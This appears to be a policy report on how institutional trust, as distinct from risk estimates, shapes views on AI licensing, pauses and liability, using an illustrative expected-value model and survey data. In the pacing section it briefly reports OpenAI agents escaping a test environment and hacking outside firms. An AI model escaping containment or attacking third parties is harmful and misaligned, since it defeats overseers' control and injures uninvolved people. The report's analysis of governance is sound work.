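# Trust in governments, companies and markets in disputes over AI regulation

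## Which institutions AI regulation proposals rely on

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, from voluntary safety rules inside companies to a worldwide halt on training stronger models. Each proposal relies on a company to follow its own rules, an agency to judge whether a model is safe, a court to award damages, or rival states to keep a promise. So a person's view of a proposal can depend on how dangerous they think AI is and on whether they expect the institutions responsible to do their jobs well.

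In a comment under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom), at not much higher than 10%. He was still "quite averse to very strong regulatory controls on AI". He cited public choice theory, the economic study of politics that assumes officials, firms and voters pursue their own interests, and he also cited the danger of totalitarianism. Someone with the same 10% estimate could want a federal agency with the power to forbid dangerous models, because they expect the agency to do roughly what the law requires. Comparing forecasts can't settle this disagreement, since much of it is about what to expect from government.

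Trust explains only part of the gap. Barnett also considered the people who would die early if rules delayed AI's benefits, and thought AIs themselves would probably have moral value.

Tabarrok argued in a post that regulating AI could itself be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but think "we have to try", because a world without it is in even more danger. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, rejected arguments of that form. Ngo wrote that people who put the risk from AI at 10% and people who put it above 80% had until recently been natural allies, but plausibly no longer were. Ngo thought the rules the more worried group wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo and Ngo both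 doubted government, but disagreed about whether that was a reason to hold back from regulating.

### What it means to trust an institution

In this report, institutional trust means the expectation that an institution will be competent, serve its stated purpose and not abuse its power. Competence means, for example, that an agency's staff can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Serving its purpose means that they use that skill for the public rather than for the industry, their party or their own careers. Not abusing its power means that the institution keeps to the powers it has and doesn't use them against critics or rivals.

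The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, makes a similar division in *Understanding the Drivers of Trust in Government Institutions in Korea*, separating competence from values (integrity, openness and fairness). It treats competence as necessary but insufficient, because people trust neither a well-meaning provider that fails to deliver nor a capable one that uses corrupt methods. The framework has no separate heading for restraint. AI gives a reason to add one, because a state that controlled the most capable models could gain a great deal of power over its own citizens.

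People can trust an institution in one respect and not in another. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan are pessimistic about the government's competence, citing its "dearth of technical expertise", but they still want it to regulate large developers. The main purpose of the rules, at least for now, would be to show officials and the public what the risks are.

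In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The essay also discusses autonomous drone armies that would obey unlawful orders where human soldiers might refuse.

James Madison argued in *Federalist 51* (1788) that a government must be able to control the governed and must then be made to control itself. With AI, these two demands can conflict, because an agency with enough engineers, money and access to understand the strongest models is also better placed to misuse them.

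Trust also differs from one institution to the next. *Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI, treats trust in technology companies, regulators and scientific experts as separate and not interchangeable. Someone who distrusts regulators may distrust companies just as much, and Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports a widespread lack of confidence in both.

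### Why the disagreement about institutions often stays hidden

A crux is a belief that would change a person's position if it alone changed. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people arguing over whether a lake is safe for swimming. One thinks it has crocodiles, the other thinks it doesn't, and either would switch sides if persuaded they were wrong about the crocodiles.

Applying the test to AI means holding the risk estimate at 10% and changing only the belief about the regulator. If Barnett would then accept licensing from a skilled, honest and restrained agency, trust is a crux. But the harm from delay would remain, and it might be enough on its own to keep Barnett opposed. CFAR, the training organisation that devised the double-crux method, allows for people who hold "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Such a person can change their mind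 about regulators and still oppose the law.

Beliefs about institutions are easy to miss in the published arguments. After about a dozen meetings with people worried about AI, the policy analyst Will Rinehart listed the main disagreements in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024): the cultural gap between Washington and San Francisco, when human-level AI might arrive, what existential risk means, and whether it is wise to act early. Trust in regulators isn't on the list, but Rinehart touches on it when he mentions that Apple had kept its AI product out of Europe because of strict regulation and adds, "Bad laws are a real threat." Much of the case against early action could depend on that claim, and Rinehart gives only one example to support it.

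Supporters of regulation leave a similar gap. Ngo had seen very little writing on how AI might become more dangerous through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Another commenter answered that nearly everyone doing serious policy work had thought about it. Kokotajlo remembered raising capture many times in conversation, even describing it as the most likely outcome. Ngo replied that thinking about a problem is different from writing a paper or even a blog post on it.

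CFAR's explanation is that people in an ordinary debate have a reason to blur the structure of their beliefs, because this makes them harder for an opponent to attack. Another explanation is probably that p(doom) estimates are easy to compare because they are numbers, while the expectation that an agency will go bad tends to come from years of reading about other agencies and feels like common sense to the person who holds it.

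The question has become more explicit since then. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the media scholar Dave Karpf replied with an article that took the central question as its title, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

### What each instrument requires

The table lists the regulatory instruments in order, from the one that leaves the most decisions to the companies to the one that stops them. A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models.

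| Instrument | What it does | Who must act well | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | A company sets, applies and can change its own safety rules | The company's leaders and board; customers, recruits and investors who reward caution | The company loosens a rule once it becomes expensive, and no outsider can stop it |
| Transparency duties | The law makes companies publish safety plans, test results and serious incidents | Companies that report honestly; researchers, journalists and voters who read the reports and react | Misleading reports pass unnoticed, or everybody sees a danger that nobody has the power to stop |
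| Mandatory outside testing | A third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation, tests models or audits safety practices | Evaluators with skill, access and independence; whoever chooses them | A lenient evaluator passes a dangerous model, and the pass reassures people wrongly |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release a covered model without prior government permission | A regulator that judges models correctly and withstands pressure from companies and politicians | The regulator approves dangerous models, blocks useful ones or shields big companies from new rivals |
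| Liability | Courts make companies pay for harm that their models cause | Courts that can trace harm to its cause; companies with the money or insurance to pay | A company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it may cause, has less reason to take care |
| Pacing | Companies slow capability gains without a full halt, for example through a waiting period | All the leading companies and their governments; monitors who can catch a cheat | Careful companies fall behind, and the least careful one sets the speed |
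| Pause | Companies stop training more capable models, in one country or worldwide | Governments that bind each other and their own secret projects, and that lift the halt when its reason ends | A hidden project carries on, or the halt outlives its purpose |

Self-governance requires trust in markets as well as in executives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works only as long as enough engineers and customers care about such practices, and Amodei concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

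Transparency duties require much less of officials than of everyone else. In 2024, Kokotajlo proposed that companies, at a minimum, tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for expecting those systems to behave as intended. This would prevent secret projects and let outsiders see how weak a safety argument was. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 Amodei had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

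Proposals for outside testing differ in who decides what to do after a failed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot block a model's deployment and the company decides, with Anthropic's, in which the government can block or reverse it. Testing also requires someone to choose the evaluator, and companies might pick the most lenient one, a practice called "evaluator shopping". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed solution, in which evaluators would have no financial ties to the company and a system would rate and assign them. The public would then also need to trust whoever runs that system.

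Licensing relies most heavily on a single agency. Before it can judge a model, the agency has to know which models need its permission, and that changes as the technology develops. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The bill did not create a licence, but a licensing law would need a similar threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. They expect companies to try to stay just under any such limit. Even an honest agency could miss dangerous models if it lacked the staff to keep updating the threshold.

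Under liability rules, courts rather than an agency judge whether a developer was careful enough, usually after harm has occurred rather than before. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages when they failed. Liability can appeal to people who distrust regulators because no official has to predict which model is dangerous. Its weakness is that no company could pay for the worst catastrophes that people fear from AI.

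Slowing AI development requires rivals to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Companies do sometimes stop by themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had to pause training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms. But pausing after an accident is a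 much smaller step than staying slow while competitors catch up.

A pause relies on states more than any other proposal does, but in one respect it relies less on regulators. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other, and inspections would partly make up for that. Kokotajlo thought a flat halt would also be harder for companies to bend than a detailed rulebook, because it is simpler. An opponent in the same thread expected a selective pause, in which centralised powers carried on in secret. A stricter measure therefore doesn't always require more trust of every kind, and somebody who fears lobbyists more than treaty-breakers could reasonably prefer a pause to a licensing agency.

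### Four outlooks

Libertarians expect officials to follow their own interests, like everyone else, and rely on competition and private choice for safety. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues for light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Progressives want strong public rules and distrust the companies that offer to help write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for thinking AI needs no regulation and warns just as firmly against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

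People with a national-security outlook rely on the state to keep dangerous capabilities away from enemies, and they doubt that rivals would honour a deal to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about China when he opposed a moratorium in September 2026 (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

Safety advocates who favour binding rules think the danger from AI is great enough to justify relying on imperfect governments, even though some of them share the libertarians' low opinion of regulators.

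Many people mix these outlooks. Johnson combined the warning about China with the view that companies, not Congress, are responsible for making AI safe. The computer engineer Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because he fears AI might bring it back. The same fear makes Barnett wary of strong controls.

### The setting in December 2026

American policy on frontier AI relies largely on companies' promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as nonbinding. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 3 December to the accord's first deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by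 31 January 2027. Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass binding law, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Londoño sees an appetite for heavier regulation in the incoming Congress, though its bills would still have to survive a presidential veto.

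## How trust can decide a policy position when the risk estimate stays the same

A small expected-value model shows how two people can agree on the risk from AI and disagree about licensing without either making a mistake. The model was made for this report and its numbers are invented, so the pattern matters more than the values.

Net benefit of licensing = *c·r·p·D* − (1 − *c*)·*H* − *K*

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without licensing.
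- *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, here 100.
- *c* is the chance that the regulator is competent and free of capture.
- *r* is the share of the risk that a good regulator removes, here 0.5.
- *H* is the harm that a bad regulator does, here 2.
- *K* is the running cost, here 1, which society pays in either case.

The model assumes that a bad regulator removes none of the risk. Doubts about a regulator's skill or purpose lower *c*, while fear that it will abuse its power mostly raises *H*.

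Suppose Ana thinks the regulator has a 70% chance of being good (*c* = 0.7), and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance (*c* = 0.2). If both put *p* at 10%, a good regulator would prevent 5 units of expected damage, and the formula reduces to 7*c* − 3. Licensing is worth having if *c* is above about 0.43. Ana's result is +1.9, so she supports the law, while Ben's is −1.6, so he opposes it.

Now suppose Ana lowers her *p* to 5%. Her result falls to +0.15, which is still just above zero, so she still supports the law. Ben opposes it, although he thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as she does.

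Ben could have several reasons for his 20%. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators often know less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. It also warns that a central AI regulator would give many other groups a place to lobby. Licensed professions, for example, could press for a rule requiring one of their members to review any AI output that competes with their work. The regulator would then be serving the AI industry's competitors at the public's expense.

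Some published calculations omit *c*. *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance that superintelligent AI goes well at 50% if it arrives by 2034 and at 70% if the world delays it until 2100. It values a good outcome at about 10^26 dollars either way, so waiting has a much higher expected value, and the post concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers would change this. But it leaves out the possibility that governments run the pause badly. Suppose a badly run pause becomes a permanent ban, which the post values at zero. Waiting is then better only if governments have more than a roughly 70% chance of running the pause well. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which does allow for a badly run pause, favours a brief pause shortly before full deployment under many assumptions, but warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm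 than good.

Economists often make the same simplification on purpose. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a "benevolent social planner" would accept in return for faster growth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar planner to measure how much competing AI developers lose by racing. Such a planner is a regulator with *c* = 1, so the comparison gives an upper limit on what public control could achieve, and an actual agency would fall some way short of it. Growiec and Prettner think the real decision will probably rest with a few political leaders or company heads who seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

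### When the danger is greater, or the regulator could do more harm

The table gives results for other values of *p* and *H*. The break-even column shows how high *c* must be before licensing is worth having.

| Risk without licensing (*p*) | Harm from a bad regulator (*H*) | Break-even *c* | Ana (*c* = 0.7) | Ben (*c* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.67 | +0.15 | −2.1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.43 | +1.9 | −1.6 |
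| 50% | 2 | 0.11 | +15.9 | +2.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.84 | −3.5 | −16 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.47 | +10.5 | −12 |

At a 50% risk and *H* = 2, Ben supports licensing too. He still expects the regulator to fail, but a one-in-five chance of halving such a large danger outweighs the drawbacks of licensing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasons somewhat like this. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" and accepts that all government rests on force, but he wants an international ban on further escalation of AI capabilities. The chips used for large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of supervised datacentres, and states would be ready to destroy a rogue one by airstrike if diplomacy failed. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with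 present knowledge, so his *p* is very high. He also says that politicians have sometimes turned out more sensible than libertarian writing had led him to believe, which suggests a higher *c*. And he wants the force to be predictable and easy to avoid, which would keep *H* down.

People who fear state abuse would say *H* = 2 is far too low. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts some restrictions for safety, but warns against measures that reduce competition among AI providers or limit advanced AI to a "blessed few", because a small unelected group could end up in control. If a bad regulator could do a fifth as much harm as the catastrophe (*H* = 20), the break-even *c* at a 50% risk returns to about 0.47, and Ana and Ben disagree again.

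With *H* = 2, Ana and Ben are on opposite sides whenever *p* is between about 5% and 26%. With *H* = 20, they are on opposite sides at every *p* above 20%, and below that, including at 10%, they both oppose the law. So greater fear of abuse widens the range of risks in which trust decides their positions, and moves that range towards higher risks.

The model so far treats *H* as fixed, but a bad regulator might make the catastrophe itself more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a fictional scene in which a regulator set up to reduce that risk rejects a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside, but approves huge computing runs for Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, which have long-standing ties to the government. If such a regulator raised the risk by a fifth, *H* would still be 2 when *p* is 10%, but it would be 10 when *p* is 50%. Ben would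 then get −4 at 50%. He would oppose licensing however high the risk went, because the break-even *c* never falls below 0.3.

In his argument with Ngo, Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks regulation may fail, but a weaker one to Ngo, who thinks governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe. A greater danger from AI makes a good regulator more valuable, but it also makes a bad one more harmful if bad regulators make AI less safe.

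### Trust in the regulator compared with trust in companies

Any judgement about a regulator also depends on who would decide if there were no regulator. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that economists too often compared an imperfect institution with an ideal one, a habit he called the nirvana approach. He wanted them to compare "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023). *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) applies this to AI licensing. Supporters of licensing often show that AI is risky and that companies handle it badly, but they also need to explain why a government with little technical expertise and slow procedures would do better.

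The same demand applies to people who prefer to leave safety to companies. Zhang argues that companies' own rules sometimes work, especially where users can see the improvement and want it. This condition fits a chatbot's wrong answers better than a rare catastrophe, which users may have no sign of until it happens.

Tabarrok argued that governments care too little about long-term and global dangers. A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would then entrust those dangers to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking future costs into account. In his example, a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such reason. Cousin_it objected that if politicians followed only their own interests, democracy would be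 pointless. The farm example also works only if buyers pay less for a farm with damaged soil. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no part of the company, so its share price would not reflect much of the damage. Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways" and said the question was whether government could be relied on to improve them.

Part of this comparison is already included in *p*, because the chance of a catastrophe without licensing depends on the technology and on how careful companies would be if left alone. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the chance would be 30% if companies took no precautions. Ana expects companies to remove nine-tenths of the danger themselves, so her *p* is 3%. Ben expects them to remove none of it, so his is 30%. With *H* back at 2, Ana gets −0.55 and Ben gets +0.4, so Ana now opposes licensing and Ben supports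 it, although she still trusts the regulator far more than he does.

Many people seem to think like Ben here. Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where people trusted each other less. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Individuals who distrusted others also wanted more government control of the economy, even where they knew the government was corrupt. The paper's explanation is that they preferred corrupt officials to dishonest businesses with nobody to restrain them. The pattern didn't hold among poor countries, and the study covered ordinary business and labour rules rather than AI. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that people who distrust government will oppose regulation.

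### How to test whether trust is a crux

In the model, the crux test is to change only a person's *c* and see whether their position flips. At a 10% risk and *H* = 2, giving Ana Ben's *c* takes her from +1.9 to −1.6, so trust is a crux. At 50%, the same change takes her from +15.9 to +2.4. She becomes much less enthusiastic but still supports the law, so trust isn't a crux. *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, uses a looser definition, under which a crux only has to change somebody's mind "a lot", and Ana's drop might well count. The drop could also matter in practice, because 3 more units of running cost would then turn her against the law.

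The test is informative only if *c* changes between values that people actually hold. If *c* falls to zero, licensing has no benefit, so anyone would oppose it at any level of risk.

A person's position can depend on both their trust and their risk estimate. If Ben's *c* stays at 0.2 and *H* at 2, he changes sides once *p* passes 26%. So showing that a change in trust would reverse someone's position doesn't show that trust matters more than their beliefs about AI.

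Barnett and Kokotajlo nearly ran such a test on a one-year pause. Barnett counted the deaths in a normal year, roughly 0.7% of people, as the direct harm of waiting. Kokotajlo accepted that figure for people who mostly care about those alive today, but thought that a year's pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett replied that his estimate of the total risk was barely higher than that, so hardly any measure could reduce it by so much. He also doubted that a pause would help in the ways proposed. In this part of the exchange they disagreed about *p* and *r*, not *c*.

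Attitudes to risk can matter just as much as trust. Growiec and Prettner's model assumes perfect trust, but the extinction risk its planner accepts still depends heavily on one assumption about values. In an example with a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth after an AI takeover, a fairly cautious planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The paper's table gives the probability as 0.0028, which its text misprints as 0.0028%.) A planner who cares more about very high future consumption accepts up to 45%. Two people could therefore agree on *p* and *c* and still want opposite policies.

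### Risk and trust may not be independent

The test assumes that people can change their minds about regulators without changing their risk estimates, which may not be true. Someone who distrusts institutions in general may expect both careless companies and a bad regulator, which means a high *p* and a low *c*. Motives can also link the two, since people who dislike a remedy sometimes come to believe less in the problem. Yudkowsky accuses opponents of AI regulation of something similar, but gives no data on how common it is.

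The same evidence can also reasonably change both numbers. Suppose researchers discover that nobody can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one. That would make a catastrophe more likely and a competent regulator less likely, because the regulator would have to tell them apart. Somebody who began with *p* = 10% and *c* = 0.6 might move to 20% and 0.3. With *H* = 2, their net benefit from licensing would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, even though their estimate of the risk had doubled.

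## What surveys and debate analyses show about trust and perceived risk

The model of Ana and Ben shows how trust can decide whether someone supports licensing, but not how many real people think like either of them. Surveys are the best evidence on that, with mixed results. In two academic surveys, the risk people see in AI predicts their support for regulation better than their trust in government does. The role of trust is clearer when researchers ask who should write the rules.

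### Trust and perceived risk among Americans

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a summer 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and for separate bans on smarter-than-human AI, datacentres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. They then tried to predict people's answers in three steps.

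Demographics, political views and exposure to AI alone explained 8% of the variance between people in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technology raised these shares to 28% and 20%. Then adding perceived risk, measured as the average of answers to one question about human extinction and three about other harm, raised both to 46%.

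The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are, and for both kinds of support it was about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
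|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | no clear effect |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

With all predictors included, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust in government is associated with about a quarter of a point more support for slowing AI, compared with about three-quarters of a point for the same rise in perceived risk.

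Much of the jump from 8% to 28% probably comes from trust in AI technology, so it is weaker evidence for institutional trust than it appears. Trusting chatbots and robots is already close to thinking that AI isn't very dangerous. The order of the steps also matters, because the analysis attributes any variation that early and later predictors both explain to the early ones. Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so by itself it would account for about 36% and 41% of the differences in support. All the other predictors together would then add only about 10 and 5 percentage points.

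This overlap has more than one possible cause. People may see little danger because they trust AI companies to be careful, just as Ana's faith in companies lowered her *p*. In that case, trust has part of its influence through perceived risk, and the full model understates that influence. Or people who see little danger may find it easy to trust the companies. Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't test what causes what. They suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk, because the link between trust and support for bans disappears when the model includes perceived risk.

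### Why trust in government can go with both less and more support

One question in the survey asked how much people trust governments. People who trusted them more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). But once Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in companies and in AI technology, more trust in government went with slightly more support for both.

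People who trust one institution tend to trust others. Trust in government correlated at 0.68 with trust in AI companies and 0.62 with trust in AI technology, and people who trust the companies and the technology see less need for restrictions. A simple comparison of people with high and low trust in government therefore largely reflects differences in general trust. After controlling for trust in companies and AI, people who trust government more are slightly more supportive of restrictions, perhaps because they expect the restrictions to work.

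A campaigner who wants to know which voters will back a ban needs the simple comparison. The controlled figure is more useful for the crux test, but it still compares different people, so it can't show what one person would do after changing their mind.

The table's measure of government trust also covers more than trust. It averages the direct question about trust with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who fears the state might agree that it has this power without trusting it to use the power well. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 3.1 for trust and about 4.8 for each question about power. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question, the effect of government trust in the full model fell to 0.08 for both slowing AI and bans, while the effects of perceived risk rose slightly, to 0.51 and 0.61.

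Part of this large gap may come from the researchers' measures. A single question gives a noisier measure than an average of four, and noise makes a link look weaker. The questions about risk and about bans also share an agree-or-disagree format, so people who tend to agree with any statement would make the two look more closely linked. And the direct question about trust was an odd way to ask about a regulator, because it presented governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems.

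### Support for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.3 out of 7, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

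People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after the researchers adjusted for country, age, education and other differences. High trust in government went with only 0.12 points more support than low trust. Chance could explain that difference, but the data fit anything from roughly zero to almost 0.3 points, so a small effect is still possible. Political ideology and trust in technology firms made no clear difference either.

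But perceived risk was a much weaker predictor here than in the American survey. High education and high income each made about as much difference as high perceived risk. People who placed AI midway between risk and opportunity supported regulation least, even less than the optimists. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variance.

The difference in wording probably explains much of this. Slowing or banning AI appeals mostly to people who fear it. An optimist can also agree that AI "requires regulation", for example because clear rules would help businesses use it, and so could opponents of licensing if they have lighter rules in mind. The trust question concerned people's own government in general, not its ability to oversee AI.

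### How trust changed when the government changed

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. In 2024, Pew had asked the same questions about confidence. The table gives the share of people who had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, or in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

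| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| The US government | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| The US government | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| US companies | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| US companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| US companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% |

The national figures barely changed, but Republicans replaced Democrats as the more trusting party. Joe Biden was president in 2024, and by February 2026 Donald Trump had been back in office for a year. The reversal seems to have happened quickly. The Next Web (2026) cites another Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI.

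When asked whether they trust the government to regulate AI, many people are probably judging whoever is in power at the time. That is reasonable, but a licensing agency would outlast the president who set it up. A Democrat who liked the idea of such an agency in 2024 and a Republican who likes it now both have to consider how the other party would run it.

Democrats now have less confidence in government than Republicans do, but they are more likely to want it to regulate AI. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 2,840 registered voters for *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026), and 65% of Democrats wanted government to regulate AI significantly, against 54% of Republicans. This suggests that low confidence in government isn't the main reason people oppose regulation. Democrats also have less confidence in companies, which may outweigh their distrust of government,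 as in the study by Aghion and colleagues. The poll has no matching figure for 2024, so it can't show whether Democrats' support for regulation fell as their confidence in government did.

### What experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasoning of people who argue about AI in public, who have usually thought more than ordinary voters about how an AI agency would work. The study covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's views on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of these arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

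The models sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. For existential risk, they compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for pairs of premises that couldn't both be true. Some of these conflicts would disappear if the speakers resolved another conflict. Koçak and colleagues call the rest root disagreements.

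One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models traced seven disagreements between them to three underlying questions. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could restrain rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when humanity might not recover from a first failure.

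Across all the pairs on existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two-thirds of root disagreements but only about 39% of the premises in these arguments. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that forecasts and causal beliefs divided them more than moral values did.

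These results can't show that beliefs about AI matter more than trust in institutions, because Koçak and colleagues sorted people by how worried they were about AI, not by which policies they wanted. Each comparison is between an optimist and a pessimist. Kokotajlo and Ngo both take the danger seriously but disagree about regulating it, so a study of this kind would never compare them. Such a study explains why people have different values of *p*, but the claim about trust is about people with the same *p*.

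The causal category also includes beliefs about institutions. Koçak and colleagues list the causal stories on each side of the existential-risk debate, and several of them depend on how companies, states or laws behave:

- Seven speakers warned that a few organisations or states could use concentrated AI power for authoritarian control.
- Nine warned that safety work, governance and public understanding would fall behind AI's capabilities.
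- Four optimists argued that people can keep AI under control, partly because societies already restrain powerful agents with safeguards and laws.
- One optimist argued that competition and open-source models would prevent any single developer from running away with the lead.

Stories about the technology itself are more common. The largest group, with 12 speakers, is about a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. But Koçak and colleagues don't report how many of the causal disagreements are about institutions, so the 40% isn't necessarily a measure of beliefs about AI alone.

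The study also gives some support to the idea that people often leave out the important parts of an argument. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers almost always stated their facts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A belief such as "regulators usually end up serving the industry" is a causal claim, so it could easily be among the unstated ones. However, the missing premises are the models' inferences, which rest on the assumption that each speaker's argument was coherent. A listener who assumed something else might infer different premises.

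### Whether to regulate, and who should hold the power

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how each feature affects the choice. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

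People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one when government, rather than companies, made the rules. This preference for government rule-making was weaker for AI in the workplace, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first, so people may have had almost no preference between government and companies at first.

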